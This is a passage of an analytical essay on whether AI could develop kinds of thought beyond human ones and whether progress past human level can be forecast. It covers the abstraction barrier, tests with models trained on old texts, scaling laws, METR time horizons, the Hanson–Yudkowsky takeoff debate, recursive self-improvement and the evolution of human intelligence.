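Vinding's other main point is that we already understand a lot about minds unlike our own. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstract, whereas we have computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on a computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. We can calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star. Naam also expects different patterns of information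 inside it to compete for resources, and thinks evolutionary theory and game theory would help us understand how.

Chimpanzees can do nothing like this with us, so the comparison with them exaggerates our ignorance. But we can work out most of these limits from the outside. If you know how many books a library holds and how fast its visitors read, you can estimate how many books they will finish in a year, but you won't know what is in them.

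Vinding adds that our theories already explain most of what we see, so future minds can only refine them. His example is the motion of the planets, which we can predict so accurately that little is left to improve. But a small gain in accuracy can come with a very large change in concepts. Physicists could have made much the same argument in 1900, when Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury's orbit by only about a hundredth of a degree per century. General relativity corrected that error by replacing the force of gravity with curved space and time.

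He uses chess to argue that humans are not all crowded near the bottom of the scale of intelligence. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put a perfect player at around 3,600. On this scale, Carlsen is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than forty years, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. This is good evidence that the human range can be wide. The distance to the top is less informative, because it depends on the game. A bright ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses as well as any superintelligence could, but this doesn't mean that ten-year-olds are close to the limit of intelligence.

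### The abstraction barrier

Today's AI models learn mainly from what people have written or made, which reflects how people already divide the world into concepts such as force and cause. According to the abstraction barrier hypothesis, they can recombine these concepts with superhuman speed and memory, but they can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has mastered so many tests so quickly. The tests cover what people can already define and check, so rapid progress towards our level might be weak evidence about progress beyond it.

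They credit the hypothesis to one of their own team, Alexander Lerchner. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that symbols exist only because someone interprets physical things as symbols. For example, the voltage in a computer chip varies continuously, and it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because engineers decided to treat low voltages as 0 and high ones as 1. Lerchner holds that only a being with experiences can draw such lines. He concludes that a machine could never become conscious just by manipulating symbols.

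That is an argument about consciousness. It establishes the abstraction barrier only if discovering new concepts requires consciousness, which is doubtful. Lerchner accepts that machines can simulate the behaviour of conscious beings. If a simulated physicist proposed a law of nature and its predictions came true, we would have a new law, whether or not the simulation felt anything.

Deutsch would object even earlier, since he thinks that every part of the brain is a computer. If he is right, and people form new concepts, then some computations form new concepts. So the strong versions of universality and the abstraction barrier contradict each other, although both imply that AI won't have thoughts we could never have. The two views agree more about current AI. Deutsch told Patel that nothing less than an AGI, by which he means a machine capable of every type of human thought, could have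 had the idea for the smartphone.

Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on consciousness. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case: metals expand when they get hot, this rod is metal, so it will expand in a fire. *Induction* infers the rule from many examples of hot metals expanding. *Abduction* forms a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Albert Einstein described this last step as a jump from experience to axioms in a letter to Maurice Solovine. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had too little data to find the theory by looking for patterns.

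As a remedy, Zahavy also suggests giving models a physically realistic simulated world to learn from, with more than just text. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI may need to form its own concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the world. Testing would take time, because chemical reactions don't run faster when an AI thinks faster. If they are right, the barrier limits one way of training AI and might delay a transition for years, but it gives no reason to think a transition is impossible.

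They also discuss an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that could point the other way. People take in and pass on information far more slowly than they process it, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to summarise the world in broad concepts. Machines can exchange far more information, so they may never learn to form such concepts, or they may form very different and more detailed ones. If so, people might struggle to follow their thoughts.

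Even if the barrier stopped every individual AI, groups of AIs might still become more capable. Genewein and colleagues note that if each AI stalled at about our level while computing power kept growing, people could run millions of them. These AIs could divide up problems and share the results, and together they might surpass any human organisation even if none of them was a genius. Such a group could be an ASI without any new kind of thought. How capable it could become depends on how many problems can be divided this way, which Genewein and colleagues leave open.

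### Testing AI on Newton and Einstein

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as it is now, but with only pre-Newtonian science in that text. They think it highly improbable that this model could arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without any concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no human could have done it either. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, thousands of people made observations, ran experiments and taught each other what they found. A fairer test would give a large population of AIs their own telescopes and laboratories, and the equivalent of a few centuries to use them.

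Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a much smaller gap. In a 2025 interview, which Genewein and colleagues quote, he asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said "clearly today, the answer is no". The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1911 for the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and realised that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, so the AI would only have to do what he did in the next four years.

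Genewein and colleagues connect this test with the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, as AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that astonished expert Go players. Transformative creativity produces a new framework, as Einstein did. They say one can argue that AI's achievements so far are mostly combinational or exploratory, and that transformative creativity may be the hallmark of ASI.

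However, an AI that passed the test would only have matched Einstein, who was human. That would be strong evidence against the barrier, but it wouldn't show that there is any kind of thinking beyond ours. If powerful AIs kept failing, this would support the barrier, as long as they failed because they couldn't form new concepts and not for a more ordinary reason.

### Models that learn only from old texts

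Ordinary models are trained on many accounts of relativity, so the test requires a model trained only on text written before the cutoff. Several teams have started to build such models, but so far there are many mundane reasons they could fail.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents another, TypewriterLM, and compares several models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

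| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 does no better than guessing, and TypewriterLM does only slightly better. Luo and colleagues warn that modern tests are unfair to these models because the words or topics may be new to them. But a model that does poorly on school science is very unlikely to discover general relativity, whether or not there is an abstraction barrier. *Chronologic* (2026) found that talkie also does poorly on questions that test historical knowledge. Its two versions scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern Google model, scored 98.

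One cause is a shortage of text. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas modern models are trained on trillions. Only about 0.13% of its tokens came from the collection of Royal Society scientific papers, and nearly all the rest came from general library books. The text was also in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from wrote in German. Even if its training text ended in exactly the right year, a model like this would have much less physics to learn from than Einstein did.

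Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest so far to running Hassabis's test. As 张 reports, Hla trained a model on data from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who can't tell gravity from acceleration. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal of light quanta. But the model usually failed, mostly imitating the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

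*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model that was trained with rewards to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off. Its task was much easier than the one physicists faced at the time, because someone who knew the answers chose the puzzles. Scientists always face many small discrepancies, most of which turn out to be errors, and have to work out which ones matter.

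A success would also be hard to trust because later knowledge leaks into these models. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the US president in 1936, and according to 张 it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Leaks can come from documents with the wrong date, from notes that librarians and editors added, and from the modern AI models that developers use to teach the historical ones to hold a conversation. To limit leaks from modern models, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to converse using only answers whose words came from old documents, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They admit that removing every leak is still difficult. A model strong enough to pass Hassabis's test would probably need far more text, which would make it harder to be sure that none of it contains a hint.

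张 reports that in July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave an AI model data from simulated planetary systems instead of old texts. The systems all obeyed Newton's laws, and the researchers wanted to see whether the model would work out the law of gravity. It came up with a different, wrong law for each system. This is better evidence for the barrier than the failures of the historical models, because one short law explained all the data and the model still missed it. But this was one model built for one task, and Mullainathan himself doesn't think that AI is incapable of new concepts. When an AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, he called it a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. If he is right, even an AI that learned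 mostly from human work can form some concepts of its own, though how large they can get is an open question.

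## The case that progress past human level is continuous and forecastable

The disputes so far have been about whether minds beyond ours could have a new kind of thought. Another group of writers mostly leaves that question open and asks what a forecaster can measure. In their view, even when a change looks abrupt, the underlying quantities, such as computing power or the accuracy of a model's predictions, move smoothly. If so, we can track those quantities up to and past the human level. These writers may expect enormous changes soon, but they also expect some warning.

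### A slightly worse version comes first

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known argument for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something astonishing, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and they rarely overlook a valuable improvement. A large jump in capability would require all of them to have missed the smaller steps before it.

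Christiano turns this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even his "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest global growth in history.

The argument is weaker when a slightly worse version of a technology is useless, as Fermi's pile was when it was a few layers short of critical. Even then, continuity can help a forecaster who knows what to measure.

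Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view using the Legg-Hutter score, on which the human level is one value along a continuum. They therefore see no need to fix the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin. They think AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AIs. They also suggest that society may face a series of transformations instead of a single one when AGI arrives.

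However, a continuous scale doesn't guarantee continuous movement, since one more step of memory can be enough to make a simple agent's score jump.

### What forecasters can track

The easiest quantity to extrapolate is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar.
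- Spending on that hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computing power. The evidence includes the falling cost of matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply it by 4.5 each year.

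Small disagreements about the factors matter a lot over a decade. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for recent models were improving about sixfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year, and after ten years it is more than 3,000 times larger than under the rounded estimate.

To forecast progress from growth in computing power, a forecaster must know how computing power affects a model's performance. Scaling laws provide part of that knowledge by relating computing power to a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about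 −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and this held across many tenfold increases.

Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. Scaling laws also don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, or whether those abilities will emerge suddenly.

Forecasters can measure abilities more directly with tests, but models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, and it then stops distinguishing between them. Ho and colleagues found a way to join many tests into one scale, which others call benchmark stitching. Their method assumes that

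score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and one two units better scores 88%. Two models need never have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. In the same way, one can compare two chess players who have never met if both have played the same opponents.

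The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December. A straight line through those two points predicts 157.9 for early March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro came out and scored 158.6. That is close for such a crude forecast, although it extrapolates only three months.

The choice of curve matters more in longer-range forecasts, because curves that fit the past about equally well can give very different forecasts. To test whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of trend, including a straight line, a line with a bend and an exponential. The units of a joined scale also depend on the statistical model behind it, so ten points near the top needn't represent the same improvement as ten points near the bottom.

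METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then test which tasks a model can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025.

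In January 2026, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 195.8 days on its old set of tasks and every 196.5 days on an enlarged set. At that rate, a horizon of five hours at the end of 2025 would reach about 18 hours a year later. But the trend since 2023 is steeper, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would bring the horizon to 40 hours.

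The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

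METR has also had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough, and by January it had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate resembles forming a new concept more than writing software to a specification does, so the smoothest part of METR's trend may be the least informative about qualitative transitions.

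### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The oldest dispute about trusting such trends predates language models. In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in weeks or less. Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge and skill. If so, no single team could produce them all faster than the world's other firms combined, especially since firms copy and buy from one another.

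Hanson based his long-run forecast on *growth modes*, periods when the human economy grew at a fairly steady rate. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 70 times faster again. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought that software copies of human brains might cause such a jump, since factories could then produce workers.

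Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, and the next jump to be similar in size to the last two.

Hanson wanted to forecast using abstractions that people had already tested on many familiar cases, such as those economists use for growth, trade and innovation. His reason was that new concepts that seem to explain the distant future are easy to invent but very hard to evaluate. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting itself relied on concepts that nobody had tested in this way.

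Yudkowsky replied with the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas. For some years after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and governments seemed able to raise employment by accepting a bit more inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Workers and firms had come to expect rising prices and changed their behaviour, so the old relationship no longer held. Lucas concluded that a past trend is a poor guide if a new policy changes whatever produced the trend.

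In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky applies this to technology. Every trend in the history of technology comes from human brains that barely changed while the trend was running. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. Now suppose the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips. After the first 18 months they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, so if the engineers kept doubling chip speed every 18 months of their own time, it would become infinite after three years of ours. Something would obviously stop this first, but a forecast of 18-month doublings would be badly wrong long before the three years were up.

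Hanson can fairly answer that farming and industry also changed what produced growth, and that his modes already include both changes. But three modes include only two transitions, which are weak evidence for the size of a third. They are even weaker evidence for its date, since an economist who studied only farming societies could have fitted their growth perfectly without predicting the steam engine.

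We can use the Lucas critique to judge when to distrust a trend, but not to find a better one. Yudkowsky recognised this and proposed that researchers model the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence. They would have to choose the model's equations, and Hanson's question about untested abstractions applies to that choice.

Hanson's advice to extrapolate a trend is good if the cause of the trend stays the same, but Yudkowsky's objection starts to apply if AI begins to do the research that produces better AI.

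### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's pretrained models predict text before any further training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so developers should compare their models by loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

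Loss began falling faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits give four to ten times.

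OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from 0.76, reaching that range would take roughly three to four years on the old trend and five or six months on the new one.

Christiano's argument is consistent with this, because the slope changed without a jump and each new model still had slightly worse predecessors. But anyone who had treated the old trend line as a law would have been wrong about the date by years, even though loss was supposed to be the most predictable quantity in the field.

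It is unclear why the line bent. The most mundane explanation is a fault in the measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is. A measurement fault in 2024 would not easily explain a bend in 2026.

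gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, offers a more convincing explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. This also fits the flat stretch before the bend, because loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

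If gw is right, the relationship between effective compute and loss may have held throughout, while the supply of effective compute was uneven. The scaling laws would then still be sound, but outsiders' forecasts would not, because people outside OpenAI knew little about its training problems and could not have predicted when the bend would occur.

The flat stretch creates a further difficulty because AI kept improving during those years. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127, although the two models had almost equal losses. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) says in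 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Someone who watched only loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress. The figure may differ for the leading companies' private models.

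In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The trend in loss changed sharply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change, Techkoll reports. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Gains in that skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat, so the two kinds of progress may have alternated.

This is awkward for the view that some underlying quantity changes smoothly. Before 2026, its defenders could say that loss was smooth and test scores were jumpy, but now they could say the reverse, using the joined test scores. With enough quantities to choose from, one will nearly always look smooth in hindsight. The view is useful for forecasting only if its defenders say beforehand which quantity they mean.

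Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That is a strong claim, but it identifies a real gap. Even OpenAI's forecast, as reported, gives a range of loss (0.68 to 0.70) at which to expect new capabilities but doesn't name any of them.

### When the trend feeds on itself

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more scaling, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AIs, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They say that forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scaling. Recursive self-improvement has no precedent to fit, and progress might explode, fade out quickly or do anything in between.

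They are especially concerned about *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth. If an exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, then after time t, in suitable units, the exponential one has reached e^t and the hyperbolic one has reached 1/(1 − t), the same formula as for the neutrons in Fermi's pile.

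| Time | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

At time 0.1, nobody could use noisy data to tell the two growth curves apart, yet at time 1 one is below 3 and the other is infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow well before then, but they say nobody knows at what point.

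The earliest data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

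Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to increase to double the rate of AI progress. Some progress comes from more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each, so labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

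*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, questions whether AI caused the acceleration. It points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In that case there is no feedback loop to extrapolate and no reason to expect another doubling soon.

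Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts more of METR's finding but is still unsure whether an explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The recent acceleration rules out the claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any speed-up. But a shortage could still slow progress later, once AI labour is abundant and research has to wait for experiments to finish.

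Christiano's argument is somewhat reassuring here. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it, and METR may have found a mediocre one. People can therefore see the self-improvement loop starting, but they can't yet tell how it will continue. Even if the speed-up at Anthropic stayed constant, METR's range would mean that ten years of progress at the old pace could take anywhere from a little over three years to almost eight. If the speed-up feeds on itself, that progress could take less than three years.

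## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

As far as anyone knows, human-level thought has appeared only once, in the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. People who expect AI to advance in jumps and people who expect it to advance smoothly both cite this case as evidence, so it matters what changed and how quickly.

### Brains, neurons and dates

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted brain cells by turning the tissue into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she gives an average of 86 billion neurons for humans and predicts 28 billion for chimpanzees, based on other primates. By these figures, humans have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

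Herculano-Houzel calls ours a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent brains have to be about 35 times larger to hold ten times as many neurons, whereas primate brains grow only in step with the number of neurons. A rodent brain the size of ours would hold just 12 billion. Our 86 billion is what she would expect of any primate brain this large. She also estimated the numbers for our extinct relatives from the size of their skulls:

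| Species | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans | 86 |

Our ancestors' brains began growing quickly about 2.4 million years ago, according to *Delegation to automaticity*, but most of our achievements came much later. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and modern science about 400.

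People may have been able to write long before they started writing. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs made by the first hunter-gatherers of their kind in Central Europe. The sequences could hold about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a Mesopotamian forerunner of writing that is little more than 5,000 years old. This is an upper limit, and the makers may have conveyed much less with the signs.

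### Scale, algorithms or culture

Human cognitive uniqueness "remains poorly understood" (Laland and Seed, 2021, *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*). Three explanations for it are especially relevant here because each implies something different about minds more intelligent than ours.

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that our ancestors became able to store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning. They think this change in quantity was enough to produce differences in kind. For example, an animal that can hold only three items in mind can't notice the pattern in ABAB, however often it sees the sequence. In their computer model, even an ideal learner had to memorise short sequences, because no rule was shorter than the sequence itself. Rules became useful once the learner could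 hold more than four or five items. Baboons do reliably better than chance only on sequences of three or four.

Other differences look like matters of degree. In one task, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 attempts to get it right 90% of the time, while children aged three to five needed about 203.

If greater scale made human intelligence qualitatively different from that of other animals, still greater scale might produce another such change. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules are too long or complex even for people. Most of us struggle with a sentence like "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", and get lost if it has one more nested clause. A mind with more capacity might find such patterns obvious. But we can still work the sentence out on paper, so our difficulty isn't the kind of absolute limit on understanding that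 Deutsch's universality rules out.

Several facts suggest that scale alone doesn't explain human intelligence. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do. *Evolution of human intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the small *Homo floresiensis*, whose brain was no bigger than a chimpanzee's but who apparently used fire and made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex varied by 100% or more between individuals. Some of that variation may be measurement error, but if one healthy person can have twice as many neurons as another, our having three times as many as chimpanzees seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in intelligence.

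Yudkowsky thinks most of the gap comes from better algorithms for processing information. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough, he argues, humans would have evolved much sooner, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests another reason for the delay. Every billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that our ancestors added needed another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape would struggle to get from raw food. Our ancestors may have had to start cooking before their brains could grow this large.

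Yudkowsky has a better argument about the value of thinking. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would shrink the brain and divert the saved energy to something else, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so more thinking must have remained useful. This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns below the human level. It is weaker evidence about returns above that level, especially as Yudkowsky himself sees no sign of strong recent selection for larger brains.

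If human intelligence arose from a change in algorithms, the next transition depends on an invention. AI developers might scale up for years without reaching it, then reach it soon after someone finds the right design.

The third explanation is culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. Sharing information explains the long delay before farming and science much better than brain size does. It also fits Vinding's observation that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory.

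Culture might have had a threshold like the one in Fermi's pile. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and then teaches one other person. On average, the skill reaches 1/(1 − p) people before someone gets it wrong, the same formula as for the neutrons, with p in place of k. The average is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the step from 90% to 95% to argue that culture could become useful quite abruptly. A commenter on Ngo's post objects that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might then spread suddenly while culture as a whole grew gradually.

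If culture made the difference, the gain may be unrepeatable, as Vinding argues. But culture seems to have had several thresholds. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of an online book, cites Max Bennett's view that technology took off only in the last several thousand years, long after language. Anyone who argues that the gain could happen only once would also have to answer a question Yudkowsky mentions: why did the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to bring larger gains than speech or writing had?

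### Dividing the credit

Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but better brains may not be the only reason, because there are also far more of us and we communicate much better. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit to working out which investments produced a portfolio's 20% gain. The more of the gain you attribute to stocks, the less you can attribute to bonds. Likewise, the more of our success we attribute to population size and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains.

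He then gives the obvious reply that the causes depend on one another. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. A human genius who grew up alone would not have discovered electricity.

Yudkowsky doesn't put percentages on the causes, and there may be no correct percentages if the causes multiply one another. Suppose, for illustration, that better brains made us 10 times as productive as chimpanzees, sharing knowledge another 1,000 times, and larger numbers another 10,000 times. The total is a hundred million, and brains contributed the smallest factor, but another tenfold gain from better brains would still multiply the total by ten. So evidence that culture contributed most of the gain doesn't show that better brains would add little.

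The full case for a one-time gain rests on two thresholds, accumulating knowledge and grasping abstractions such as algebra, and on the claim that no others remain. Yudkowsky finds the part about abstraction weaker than the part about communication. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, which suggests to him that our species has only just crossed the second threshold, but he has no measurement of how far past it we are.

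### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano has a different reason for not expecting AI to repeat the human jump. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, not ones that did science or accumulated culture. It doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly when it starts to matter. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so it should improve more smoothly.

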